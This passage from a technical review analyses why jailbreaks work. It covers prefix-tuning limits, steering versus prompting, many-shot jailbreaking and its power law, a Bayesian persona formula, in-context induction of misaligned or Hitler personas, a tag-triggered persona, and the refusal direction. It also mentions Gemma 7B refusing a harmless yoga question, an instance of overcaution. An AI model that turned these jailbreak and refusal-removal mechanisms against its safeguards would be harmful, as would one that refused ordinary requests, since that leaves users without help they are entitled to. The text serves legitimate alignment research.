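Petrov and colleagues explain the limit in terms of what attention can look at. Put one prefix vector $s$ in front of a text. A token that used to give three earlier tokens shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 may now give half its attention to the prefix and 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 to the others. The ratios between the three haven't changed, because the prefix only adds a term to the denominator of softmax. If $o_i$ is the head's output at token $i$ without the prefix and $\alpha_i$ is the share that the prefix takes, the new output is

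$$o_i' = \alpha_i W_V s + (1 - \alpha_i)\,o_i.$$

So the prefix mixes in one constant vector, $W_Vs$, and the text affects only the size of its share. This resembles a steering vector whose strength varies from token to token. A longer prefix supplies more vectors to mix, but in the paper's experiments the shares among them hardly changed with the input. Fine-tuning can change the query and key matrices, and therefore the ratios.

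Petrov and colleagues tested this by training a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits into ascending order. It sorted 91% of new sequences correctly, attending to the smallest digits first. After full fine-tuning, it sorted in descending order with 85% accuracy. With prefix-tuning, its accuracy on the descending task was 0%, because no prefix could make it attend to the largest digits first.

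Prefixes did well when the model already had the required skill. The model was trained on a random mixture of four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two), and nothing in the input indicated which task to perform. A prefix raised its accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. In a 40-layer model, a prefix could also combine two skills, sorting the digits and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. But it reached only 1% on a task that needed a new skill, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. A rank-one LoRA adapter on the MLPs of a 4-layer model reached 92% on that task, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored 0%.

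Petrov and colleagues conclude that if prompts can bring out skills but can't add new ones, a successful jailbreak shows that safety training hid the harmful skill without removing it. They acknowledge that the experiments support this only for small models on toy tasks. A model that had lost the skill would look safe under every prompt, but someone with the weights could still train the skill back in.

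The equation above describes one attention layer. In the next layer, the text's own vectors already contain some information from the prefix, so the attention ratios can change. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing between them. The prefix adds terms to the score between two tokens that depend on either token separately. Fine-tuning can also add a term that depends on both tokens together, which the prefix cannot do. They take this to mean that prefixes remain less expressive than fine-tuning in deep models.

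Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, dispute that explanation for modern language models. In their experiments, prefixes changed the attention patterns of deep models considerably and still performed poorly, so an inability to change attention can't be the reason. They attribute the poor performance to competition inside softmax, where a long prefix takes attention away from the input and a long input leaves too little for the prefix. Their remedy replaces the prefix with a trained matrix outside softmax, and it beat ordinary prefix-tuning by 29.4 percentage points and LoRA by 8.1 on average over six few-shot settings. They still use the single-layer equation themselves, but they reject the step from one layer to a deep network. Their remedy also moves away from prompting, because a trained matrix added to every attention layer is in effect a weight change.

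Pretraining imposes a different kind of limit on prompts. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a model trained to predict flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Suppose the model is then used on coins that come up heads either 20% or 80% of the time. After a long run of heads, the correct probability of heads on the next flip is close to 80% and never above it. But an ideal predictor for the original training keeps raising its estimate towards 100%, and a prompt of earlier flips can only delay this. Soft prompts improved the trained network's predictions but did not overcome the limit. Changing the weights can overcome it, because that alters how the model updates its estimate.

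### Transformers that prompts can program

Other theorems seem to conflict with these limits. In the paper that contains the two-example limit, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also prove that, for any desired accuracy, a single transformer can approximate every function in a broad class, given a suitable soft prompt for each function. The functions in this class have outputs that change at a bounded rate as the inputs change. The researchers divide the inputs and outputs into a fine grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, and build a transformer that uses the prompt as an index to select which function to compute.

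Several later results have the same form. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov and colleagues' follow-up to their work on limits, shows that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function with the right prefix. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) gets a similar result with short prompts and an 8-layer transformer whose first layer has an unusual activation function. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one finite transformer can compute every computable function, given the right prompt for each.

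These proofs all rely on weights chosen in advance so that the network responds to prompts in the required way. Petrov and colleagues say this is why their two findings don't conflict. A network can follow instructions in a prompt without changing its attention pattern if someone has designed it to do so, but training on ordinary text doesn't necessarily produce such a network.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, remove the need for special weights. They prove that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a similar class if it gets the right soft prompt. The construction uses an old statistical method, which estimates $f(x)$ from known values $y_i$ at points $x_i$ by giving more weight to nearby points:

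$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-|x - x_i|^2/2h^2}\,y_i}{\sum_i e^{-|x - x_i|^2/2h^2}}.$$

Softmax attention is also a weighted average with exponential weights. Expanding the square gives a term $|x|^2$ that cancels between the numerator and denominator, leaving an exponent that is linear in $x$. An attention score can reproduce this exponent, so Hsu and Lai solve linear equations for one soft token per known point. These equations have a solution for almost all random weights.

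This is consistent with the two-example limit, where no soft prompt of any length worked, because the two settings differ in their last token. In Hsu and Lai's setting, the last token is the input $x$, so attention over the prompt changes with $x$. In the two-example dataset, the last token is always $x_0$, so it always gets the same vector from the prompt.

Hsu and Lai's network is untrained, so all its information about the function comes from the prompt, which they compute from a list of the function's values. An attacker who used this method to get dangerous instructions out of a model would have to know them already. The result also requires soft tokens, whose vectors can become very long as the approximation improves. It shows that prompting is in principle a powerful way to program a network, but it provides no evidence that someone typing ordinary words can make a safety-trained model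 do anything in particular.

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, ask directly whether every output has some input that produces it. A function with this property is surjective. They prove that a transformer is surjective if each layer normalises its input and adds its result to the residual stream, as most current designs do. The argument is short. Such a layer computes

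$$g(x) = x + f(\text{LN}(x)),$$

where LN is the normalisation. The normalised vector has limited length, so $f$ can't add more than some fixed amount $M$. To find an input that gives a chosen output $y$, we need an $x$ with $x = y - f(\text{LN}(x))$. The right-hand side is continuous in $x$ and never longer than $|y| + M$, so it maps a large enough ball into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some point in the ball stays where it is. That point is the input we want.

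Jiang and Haghtalab used input vectors to make GPT-2 produce a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published in 2025, years after the model was trained. They conclude that, in theory, safety training can't stop these architectures from producing harmful output. But their result assumes that an attacker can choose any input vector at every position, including the positions where the output appears. They note that it doesn't directly apply to text attacks, where the input must consist of words and the model writes one token at a time.

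### Steered states that no text produces exactly

Steering moves a model's activations to new points in the vector space. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem shows that, in the architectures it covers, any set of steered activations can be reproduced exactly by some sequence of input vectors. But *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no text prompt can reproduce them.

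Their proof starts with two prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and a steering vector $v$. Write $F(s;\Theta)$ for the activation that a model with weights $\Theta$ computes at some layer and position. In simplified form, the steered activation on $s$ equals the ordinary activation on $s'$ exactly when

$$g(\Theta, v) = |F(s';\Theta) - F(s;\Theta) - v|^2 = 0.$$

Transformers with smooth activation functions are real-analytic, meaning a power series describes them near every point, so $g$ is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, so one choice of weights and vector for which $g$ isn't zero is enough to rule out the first case. Such a choice exists with $v = 0$, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. For randomly drawn weights and a random vector, the probability that a given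 text matches is therefore zero. There are only countably many texts, so the probability that any text at all matches is also zero.

In practice, people usually compute a steering vector from the model itself, as the difference between its average activations on two sets of prompts, so the vector isn't random. Mishra and colleagues cover this case by treating the vector as a function of the weights and constructing a set of weights for which the match fails. They need mild assumptions about the two sets, such as that the prompts don't all have the same length. They also prove that if someone chooses a vector to produce a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ again at the next. The result extends to trained models because gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids the exceptional cases.

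They then looked for matching prompts in three small models, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They used two steering vectors, one that turned off refusal and one that gave the model an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each.

The first test used SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. With ordinary activations, it recovered every prompt. With steered activations, it failed at the first token every time, and the closest-matching tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, which the model then answered normally. The test is demanding for text because the first token has nothing before it to attend to. Only a different token can change its activation, so even a perfect jailbreak would fail there.

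The second test allowed longer prompts. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 harmful questions with compliant answers before the test question, an attack that often gets past refusals, and measured how far the activations on the question and answer were from the steered ones. In Llama, the distance grew with the number of examples, even as the model refused less often. They infer that prompting and steering work differently inside the model. But the distance adds up differences in all directions of the residual stream, most of which may have nothing to do with refusal, and a long prefix changes many things at once. The measure of success was also crude, since it counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase. In one answer they print, the model was asked for a hacking tool after 64 examples and offered a social media programme to promote a secure network.

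Three further attempts failed. Trained prefixes of up to 15 soft tokens didn't make the model write the steered answer, and an automatic prompt optimiser produced a prompt that the model refused. In the last attempt, the prompt contained the steered answer and an instruction to copy it. Llama copied the answer word for word, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones.

### Why an exact match is the wrong test

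Mishra and colleagues conclude that success with steering doesn't establish that a model is vulnerable to prompts. This is logically correct, but their theorem supports it less than it appears to. The theorem places no condition on the size of the steering vector, so the proof treats a vector that turns off refusal the same way as one that does nothing. If someone adds a random vector with a length of one billionth to a model's activations, the answer will almost certainly stay the same, yet almost surely no prompt produces exactly the new activations. This is because texts up to a given length produce a finite number of states, and a random shift from one of them has no chance of landing exactly on another.

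Different internal states can produce the same behaviour. If "Here" is the most likely next token by a clear margin, it will also be the most likely for every state close enough to the current one. The states that lead to a harmful answer therefore fill regions of the space, and an attacker needs only one prompt whose state falls in such a region. That state may be far from the steered one, as the copying experiment illustrates. Mishra and colleagues' claim that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt" therefore goes beyond what they have proved about activations. Elsewhere they allow that a prompt may break a model's safeguards just as successfully without resembling steering.

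Mishra and colleagues leave the question of near matches to future work, and counting prompts doesn't settle it. A grid with ten positions along each of the 2,880 directions of gpt-oss's residual stream has $10^{2880}$ points, and there are about as many texts of 543 tokens in that model's vocabulary. If the states these texts produce were spread evenly, there would be enough to put one near every point. They surely aren't, and how unevenly they are spread has to be measured. Rounding also makes exact matches possible. The theorem doesn't cover rounding, though a version of Llama with 4-bit weights gave similar results in their tests.

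The paper's most useful evidence on vulnerability comes from a separate experiment that doesn't involve matching activations. The experiment forced seven models to begin their answers to 572 harmful requests with the word "Here", and compared this with steering. Llama-3-8B complied with 3.8% of the requests normally, 92.8% with the forced first word and 99.0% with steering. The two attacks were also about equally effective on most of the other models. A version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist disturbances to its activations complied with none of the requests when it had to start with "Here", but with 91% under steering. So a model can resist one text-based attack and still comply under steering. Testing one fixed word doesn't show whether that model would also resist better prompts.

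### Steering one token in place of a prompt token

An exact match is possible under a weaker requirement. Zhu and Zhu (October 2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compare a single attention head's output after adding a token to the end of the prompt with its output after steering the last existing token instead. They hold all other activations fixed.

The head gives each earlier token $j$ an attention weight $a_j$ and a value $v_j$, and outputs $\sum_j a_jv_j / \sum_j a_j$. Adding a prompt token $p$ adds $a_pv_p$ to the top of this fraction and $a_p$ to the bottom. The last existing token, $n$, can do the work of both if steering changes its weight and value to

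$$a_n + a_p \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{a_nv_n + a_pv_p}{a_n + a_p}.$$

For example, if $a_n = 1$ and $a_p = 3$, the steered token needs a weight of 4 and a value made up of one quarter $v_n$ and three quarters $v_p$. If $h_n$ and $h_p$ are the activations of the two tokens, a steering vector that achieves this is

$$r = \frac{a_p}{a_n + a_p}(h_p - h_n) + c\,z.$$

The first part produces the right value because values are a linear function of activations. For the second part, we choose a direction $z$ that the value matrix sends to zero, so the value doesn't change, and adjust the number $c$ until the attention weight is right. This works if moving along $z$ changes the attention score, which is the condition in Zhu and Zhu's theorem.

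The vector $r$ is exact for one query (one later token attending to the steered token) and for any other query that differs from it only in directions perpendicular to two particular key vectors. For all other queries, the error is at most a constant times the distance from this set of exact queries. Longer prompts add key vectors to which the difference must be perpendicular, so the set usually shrinks. When Zhu and Zhu measured the error in real models, it grew with the distance, and the match generally worsened with more prompt tokens or more steered tokens.

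This is consistent with the result from Mishra and colleagues, who compare the full activation at each token. Zhu and Zhu compare only what one head passes to a later token, so the steered token's own activation can still be very different from any in the prompted model. Their match also covers only one layer, with everything else held fixed, and they do not address equivalence across a whole model. But their error bound is closer to what a safety argument needs, because it describes how an imperfect match gets worse instead of treating every imperfect match as a failure.

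The rank-one theorem and Zhu and Zhu's result both start from a prompt and construct an internal change that imitates its effect. Neither paper gives a bound for the reverse case, on how closely any text can imitate a steering vector's effect on the model's answers. A developer who keeps the weights private and finds that steering turns off refusal would want such a bound.

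## How examples in a prompt and steering add up

Researchers can measure how many examples in a prompt change a model's answers as much as a given amount of steering does, even without a theorem on how closely text can imitate steering. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives a short formula that predicts this number on personality tests. The formula treats each example as evidence about which persona the model should continue, and steering as an increase in one persona's starting probability. It builds on research into a jailbreak that consists entirely of examples.

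### Many-shot jailbreaking

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then ended each prompt with the question they wanted answered. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions that test for malign traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral.

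The examples don't have to be about the attacker's topic. For questions about deception, a mixture of examples from all the other harmful categories worked as well as examples of deception, although examples of discrimination alone failed. So an attacker who can't write examples of weapons instructions, because they don't have any yet, could use other harmful material instead.

Anil and colleagues found that the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer after $n$ examples follows a power law:

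$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer})] = Cn^{-\alpha} + K.$$

$C$ reflects how unlikely the answer is at the start, and $\alpha$ is the rate at which examples make it more likely. Ordinary safety training raised $C$ but did not lower $\alpha$. The researchers then trained models to respond harmlessly to prompts with up to ten harmful examples, and tested them with up to 30. These models complied less often with short prompts, but further examples still raised the probability of compliance at about the same rate as before. Larger models had a larger $\alpha$, so they needed fewer examples.

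Developers can also add text to a prompt to defend against attacks. Warnings placed before and after the prompt cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%, while examples of refusals placed before it cut the rate only to 54%.

### Evidence, priors and log-odds

Bigelow and colleagues treat the model as if it were estimating which of two speakers it should imitate, one with a persona $c$ (a psychopath, say) or one without it, $c'$. For a context $x$, Bayes' rule gives

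$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}.$$

The left-hand side, $L$, is the log-odds of the persona. The persona's probability is $1/(1+e^{-L})$, so it is 50% when $L$ is 0, 99% when $L$ is 4.6 and 1% when $L$ is −4.6. The first term on the right is the prior, which comes from training, and the second is the evidence in the context.

If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, $N$. But later examples add less, and Bigelow and colleagues take the rate of decline from the power law. If the $n$-th example contributes $An^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ below 1, the total is approximately

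$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} An^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

For steering, they assume that the persona has its own direction in the model's activations, and that the log-odds rise steadily along it. Adding the steering vector at strength $m$ then raises the log-odds by $am$, where $a$ is a constant. This amount is the same for every prompt, just as a fixed steering vector adds the same amount to every activation, so steering has the same effect as changing the prior. The full formula is

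$$L = b + am + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $b$ is the prior log-odds. The persona becomes more likely than not when $L$ passes zero, which happens at

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b + am}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

(If $b + am$ is already positive, the persona dominates without any examples.) Researchers fit this curve to a model's measured behaviour by adjusting four numbers, $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$. Unlike the rank-one theorem, it is not a proven result about transformers.

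### A worked example

These parameters are invented to illustrate the formula. Suppose the prior log-odds are −9.2, a probability of about one in 10,000, and the evidence from $N$ examples equals $\sqrt{N}$. The first example then adds 1 to the log-odds, and the 85th adds only about 0.05. The tipping point is at $9.2^2$, or about 85 examples.

Suppose the developer does more safety training, which lowers the prior log-odds by another 4.6, to odds of about one in a million. The tipping point rises to $13.8^2$, or about 190 examples. If someone instead steers the original model by +4.6, the tipping point falls to $4.6^2$, or about 21.

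| Examples in the prompt | Original model (%) | After more safety training (%) | Original model, steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.006 | 35 |
| 64 | 23 | 0.3 | 97 |
| 100 | 69 | 2.2 | 99.6 |
| 256 | 99.9 | 90 | 99.999 |

With 64 examples in the prompt, the extra training cuts the persona's probability from 23% to 0.3%, but with 256 examples, the retrained model shows the persona 90% of the time. A developer who stopped testing at 64 examples might reasonably think the training had solved the problem.

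Steering the retrained model by +4.6 exactly cancels the extra training and brings the tipping point back to 85. The same steering therefore replaces 105 examples in the retrained model but only 64 in the original, so the number of examples that a given amount of steering replaces isn't fixed.

In this model, training that only lowers a prior delays the tipping point without removing it, because the evidence grows without limit as examples are added. The delay may still be long enough in practice, since a context has a maximum length. But with these parameters, moving the tipping point to 10,000 examples would require a prior probability of about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. To remove the tipping point, training would have to change how much the examples count. It could bring $\gamma$ down to zero, or make each new example's contribution shrink faster than $1/n$ so that the total evidence levels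 off below the amount needed, but the training that Anil and colleagues tried did neither.

### How well the formula predicts behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each, they had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a particular statement. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half and "No" to the rest, so a model couldn't match it by always agreeing. They gave Llama-3.1-8B between 0 and 128 answered questions and steered it at one layer, using the difference between average activations as the vector. They recorded the model's probability of giving the persona's answer to a new question, averaged over 100 random sets of examples.

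Averaged over the five personas, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting. The correlation was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. Predicted and measured tipping points had correlations of 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. In a different kind of task, where the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news, the correlation was 0.96.

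These are good fits, but many of the held-out strengths were only 0.1 away from strengths used in the fitting. The test therefore shows that the formula can fill gaps in the data for one model and one persona. A developer would still have to refit it for a new model or a new kind of harm. For example, Llama-3.1-70B followed the same kind of curve as the 8-billion-parameter version but adopted the personas after only a few examples. Writing a working cyberattack is also much harder than agreeing with a psychopath's statements, because it requires knowledge as well as willingness.

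The formula fails under strong steering. Past a certain strength, which differed between personas, the probability of the persona's answer fell back towards 50%, even with many examples in the context. Xu and colleagues saw a similar loss of sensible output with large changes of all kinds. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

Bigelow and colleagues did not test whether safety training changes only the prior. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted a related formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The tuning lowered the prior for harmful answers and for malign personas, but with enough examples the estimated probability of the harmful behaviour still approached its maximum. In small models trained on artificial data, however, enough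 further training could suppress learning from examples of the unwanted tasks, although larger models needed more of it. Training on pairs of better and worse outputs changed both the priors and what those small models had learned about each task.

Other curves fit the data as well as the Bayesian formula from Arora and colleagues, so they don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian. Across seven real models, the average error was 0.163 for their formula, 0.160 for a logistic curve, and 0.164 and 0.168 for two power laws. Even if models aren't Bayesian, the prediction that safety training only delays a jailbreak holds as long as harmful answers keep becoming more likely as examples are added. Anil and colleagues measured this increase directly over the prompt lengths they tried.

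### A theorem about prompting any behaviour

A year before the work on many-shot jailbreaking, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion mathematically. They split the probabilities that a model assigns to texts into a badly behaved component, $P_-$, and a well-behaved one, $P_+$:

$$P = \pi P_- + (1-\pi)P_+.$$

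Here $\pi$ is the prior weight of the bad component. After a prompt $s$, the odds of the bad component become

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

A prompt that is much more likely under $P_-$ than under $P_+$ therefore shifts the model towards bad behaviour. Suppose that each new sentence drawn from $P_-$ raises the logarithm of this ratio by more than $\beta$ on average, however long the prompt already is. Also suppose that sentences have scores from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and that the average score of $P_-$ never exceeds some negative number $r$, whatever the prompt. Then for any small $\varepsilon$, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $r + \varepsilon$, with a length in sentences of

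$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\pi} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\Big).$$

With invented numbers again, if $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker needs 13 sentences for a prior of one in 10,000 and 18 for a prior of one in a million. The attacker needs only five more sentences for a prior a hundred times lower because evidence here grows in proportion to length rather than to the square root of length.

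Wolf and colleagues extended the result to other situations. If the developer puts a safety prompt first, the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to the safety prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for $P_+$, so the attacker needs more text in total than in a single prompt. If the developer samples $k$ answers and shows only the best, the attacker needs about $(\log k)/\beta$ more sentences.

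A non-zero probability isn't enough for the theorem to guarantee that a prompt can bring out a behaviour, though people often summarise it that way. The model in the earlier example almost always answers "No", whatever the context, and gives "Yes" a tiny probability that no prompt can raise. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it has no component that keeps answering "Yes". If it had one with a fixed weight, long runs of "Yes" would be far more common than if each "Yes" were an independent rare event.

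Any distribution can be split into two components this way, so the split itself is not a demanding assumption. The demanding assumptions are that the bad component stays bad after every prompt and that the two components stay distinguishable. Wolf and colleagues show that the second assumption can be weakened to let the difference between the components shrink as a power of the prompt's length. Bigelow and colleagues assume this kind of decline for their examples.

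The proof also builds its prompt by sampling from $P_-$, which nobody can extract from a real model. In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues instead sampled text from a copy of Llama 2 13B that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. This text misaligned the original chat model after about three sentences, close to the length their formula predicted. They also estimated that $\beta$ was five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained one. They conjectured from this that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to pick out with a prompt.

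Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, objected that theories of this kind lacked direct tests on realistic models. They recorded internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images, under different sets of examples. They then sorted the states into one to four clusters, and two clusters fit best after a penalty for complexity. The objection is slightly unfair, because Wolf and colleagues had already reported that good and bad inputs form clusters in Llama models. Neither result establishes the theorem's assumptions. Different contexts may produce different clusters for many reasons, and finding a harmful cluster doesn't show that it stays harmful after every prompt.

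### Longer contexts in current models

Anil and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, but later work still finds the effect. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks on several models that read text and images succeeded more often as the number of harmful examples grew.

Zhang and colleagues also treat harmless examples as evidence in the other direction. If a harmful example adds as much to the log-odds as a harmless one subtracts, a prompt with equal numbers of both leaves the log-odds at their prior value. Adding harmless examples to every prompt can therefore serve as a defence, but it makes the model less useful. With eight harmless examples per prompt, the average benchmark score of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 79.1 to 76.8. To limit this loss, their method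 adds them only when a separate detector rates the input as uncertain, and refuses the request when the detector rates the risk as high.

Examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour in a prompt can also affect answers to unrelated questions. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, found this in Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen models. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered three models, between 2% and 17% of answers were misaligned after 64 examples, and up to 58% after 256. Larger models were usually more susceptible, and explicit reasoning did not reliably prevent the effect. They explain the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context. Consistent with this, instructions to prioritise safety reduced the effect, and instructions to prioritise the context increased it.

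*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the effect of harmful text in a prompt depends on its framing as well as its content, so the amount of harmful text alone is not a good measure of $N$. The paper points out that prompts in studies of this effect repeat a question-and-answer format and end with an empty space for the assistant's reply, which encourages the model to continue in the same way. The same passage may therefore have a much larger effect as the assistant's own earlier answer than as a document it has retrieved.

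Long conversations can also change behaviour when nobody is attacking the model. *DelusionEval* (2026) measured how often chatbots show behaviour linked to users' delusions. In longer conversations, GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour and discouraged violence less often. The content of the earlier turns did not fully explain the change, so length seems to have some effect of its own. The belief formula has no term for length, because $N$ counts only examples of the persona.

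### Personas from biographical facts

The examples need not be harmful. Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* that fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names can make it behave as if it lived in the 19th century. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) produced similar changes using examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. They gave Llama 3.3 70B questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and favourite music. Each fact was harmless by itself, and none named him.

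After five to ten facts, with a tipping point at about six, the model began to give Hitler's name and family details as its own. The researchers asked it five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. The average fell from about 92 to about 53, and to between 20 and 30 with 32 facts. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell less, from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 adopted the identity almost as readily, but its alignment score fell only to 70 to 80.

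The identity curve fitted the formula from Bigelow and colleagues well, but the effect doesn't occur with every kind of fact. Up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or old bird names left the persona essentially unchanged, even though Betley and colleagues had changed it by fine-tuning on these datasets. Berczi and colleagues suggest that context can bring out only a persona that the model already knows well from pretraining. This agrees with evidence from prefix-tuning, where prompts selected existing skills more easily than they added new ones.

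Berczi and colleagues also tried the reverse, using context to undo a persona learned in fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then filled its context with counterexamples, which were ordinary assistant answers such as "I don't wear glasses because I have no body." After two passes through the training data, the model claimed to be Hitler 71% of the time, and the counterexamples restored 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, it claimed to be Hitler 99% of the time, and the counterexamples restored only 14%. The log-odds of the identity had risen from 0.9 to 4.6, so the belief model also predicts that the same counterexamples would have less effect.

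Counterexamples can also make the persona more likely to appear. The researchers trained another version of GPT-4.1 to show the persona only when a question carried a particular tag. Without counterexamples, tagged questions brought out the persona's identity 60% of the time. Tagged counterexamples reduced this to zero, but untagged ones raised it to 72%. The model seems to have treated ordinary assistant answers without the tag as confirmation that the tag determines whether the persona appears. Describing such a model requires two priors for the persona, one for tagged text and one for untagged text.

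When a reader tried to reproduce the Llama experiment, the model sometimes wrote that someone seemed to be compiling a profile of a person. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen this too, and that personas from context are largely role-play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) examined this in the same model. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, to distinguish true statements from false ones. Then they gave the model historical personas and checked how the probe scored false claims that the person would have believed. For Charles Darwin, one such claim was that light travels through an invisible "aether".

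Prompts and biographical facts changed what the model said but had little effect on the probe's scores. Fine-tuning that made the model broadly misaligned had a much larger effect. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, it raised the score of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time when challenged. But fine-tuning on a historical persona raised the score of that persona's false beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended them 14% of the time. By this measure, a persona trained into the weights can have as little effect on what the model represents as true as one given in the context.

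## How safety training is stored in the network

In the belief formula, safety training is a single number that makes bad behaviour less likely at the start. Inside the network, it is a change $\Delta W$ to each of many matrices, and if that change has low rank, another low-rank change can cancel it. A prompt's implicit weight change has rank one. How easily it can cancel a low-rank safety update depends on which inputs the update responds to and what the update adds to them.

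### An update that responds to unsafe inputs

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how safety training is stored in the network, using small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each instruction paired an operation with an object, because whether a request is dangerous depends on both. Designing a bomb is dangerous, for example, but designing a bicycle or writing a history of bombs is not. After teaching the models to follow instructions, the researchers used three kinds of safety fine-tuning to make them answer unsafe instructions with a special "null" token.

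The safety fine-tuning made only a small change to the first matrix of each MLP examined. This change had a strong effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. It changed the output mostly in directions that the original matrix $W$ couldn't produce, known as the null space of $W^\top$. Almost any update would write into these directions to some extent, but ordinary fine-tuning wrote into them much less than safety fine-tuning did.

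A small example shows how this can work. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose the second input number is large when a request looks dangerous.

| Request | Input | Output before safety training | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Unsafe | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Unsafe but disguised | (1, 0.1) | (1.1, 0) | (1.1, 0.3) |

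The second output was always zero before, so later layers can treat a large value as a signal to refuse. Someone with the weights can remove the signal for every request by changing the 3 back to zero. A prompt can't change the 3, but it can change the input, as in the last row.

Successful jailbreaks in the artificial language worked much like that row. Against models trained on pairs of better and worse answers, one type of attack succeeded 97.2% of the time and another 31.5%. The more successful attack produced activations closer to those of safe inputs, and $\Delta W$ affected them about as little as it affected safe ones. Jain and colleagues analysed only successful attacks, which must avoid a refusal somehow, but their result shows how they avoided it. The attacks did not trigger the safety update, rather than triggering it and then overriding the refusal in a later layer.

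The researchers reported similar patterns in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. For these models, they compared the pretrained versions with the released chat versions, so the differences include everything the developer did to turn the models into assistants. In the small models, safety fine-tuning also changed the activations of unsafe inputs so that a single direction accounted for nearly 62% of their variance, compared with 12% for safe inputs.

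### The refusal direction

Full-sized chat models also have a direction that largely controls refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one in the residual stream of each of 13 open-weight models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it from all of a model's activations made the model answer most of the harmful requests it had previously refused, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

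Removing a direction from the activations is exactly equivalent to a fixed change in the weights. If $r$ is a vector of length one, removing it from an activation $x$ gives

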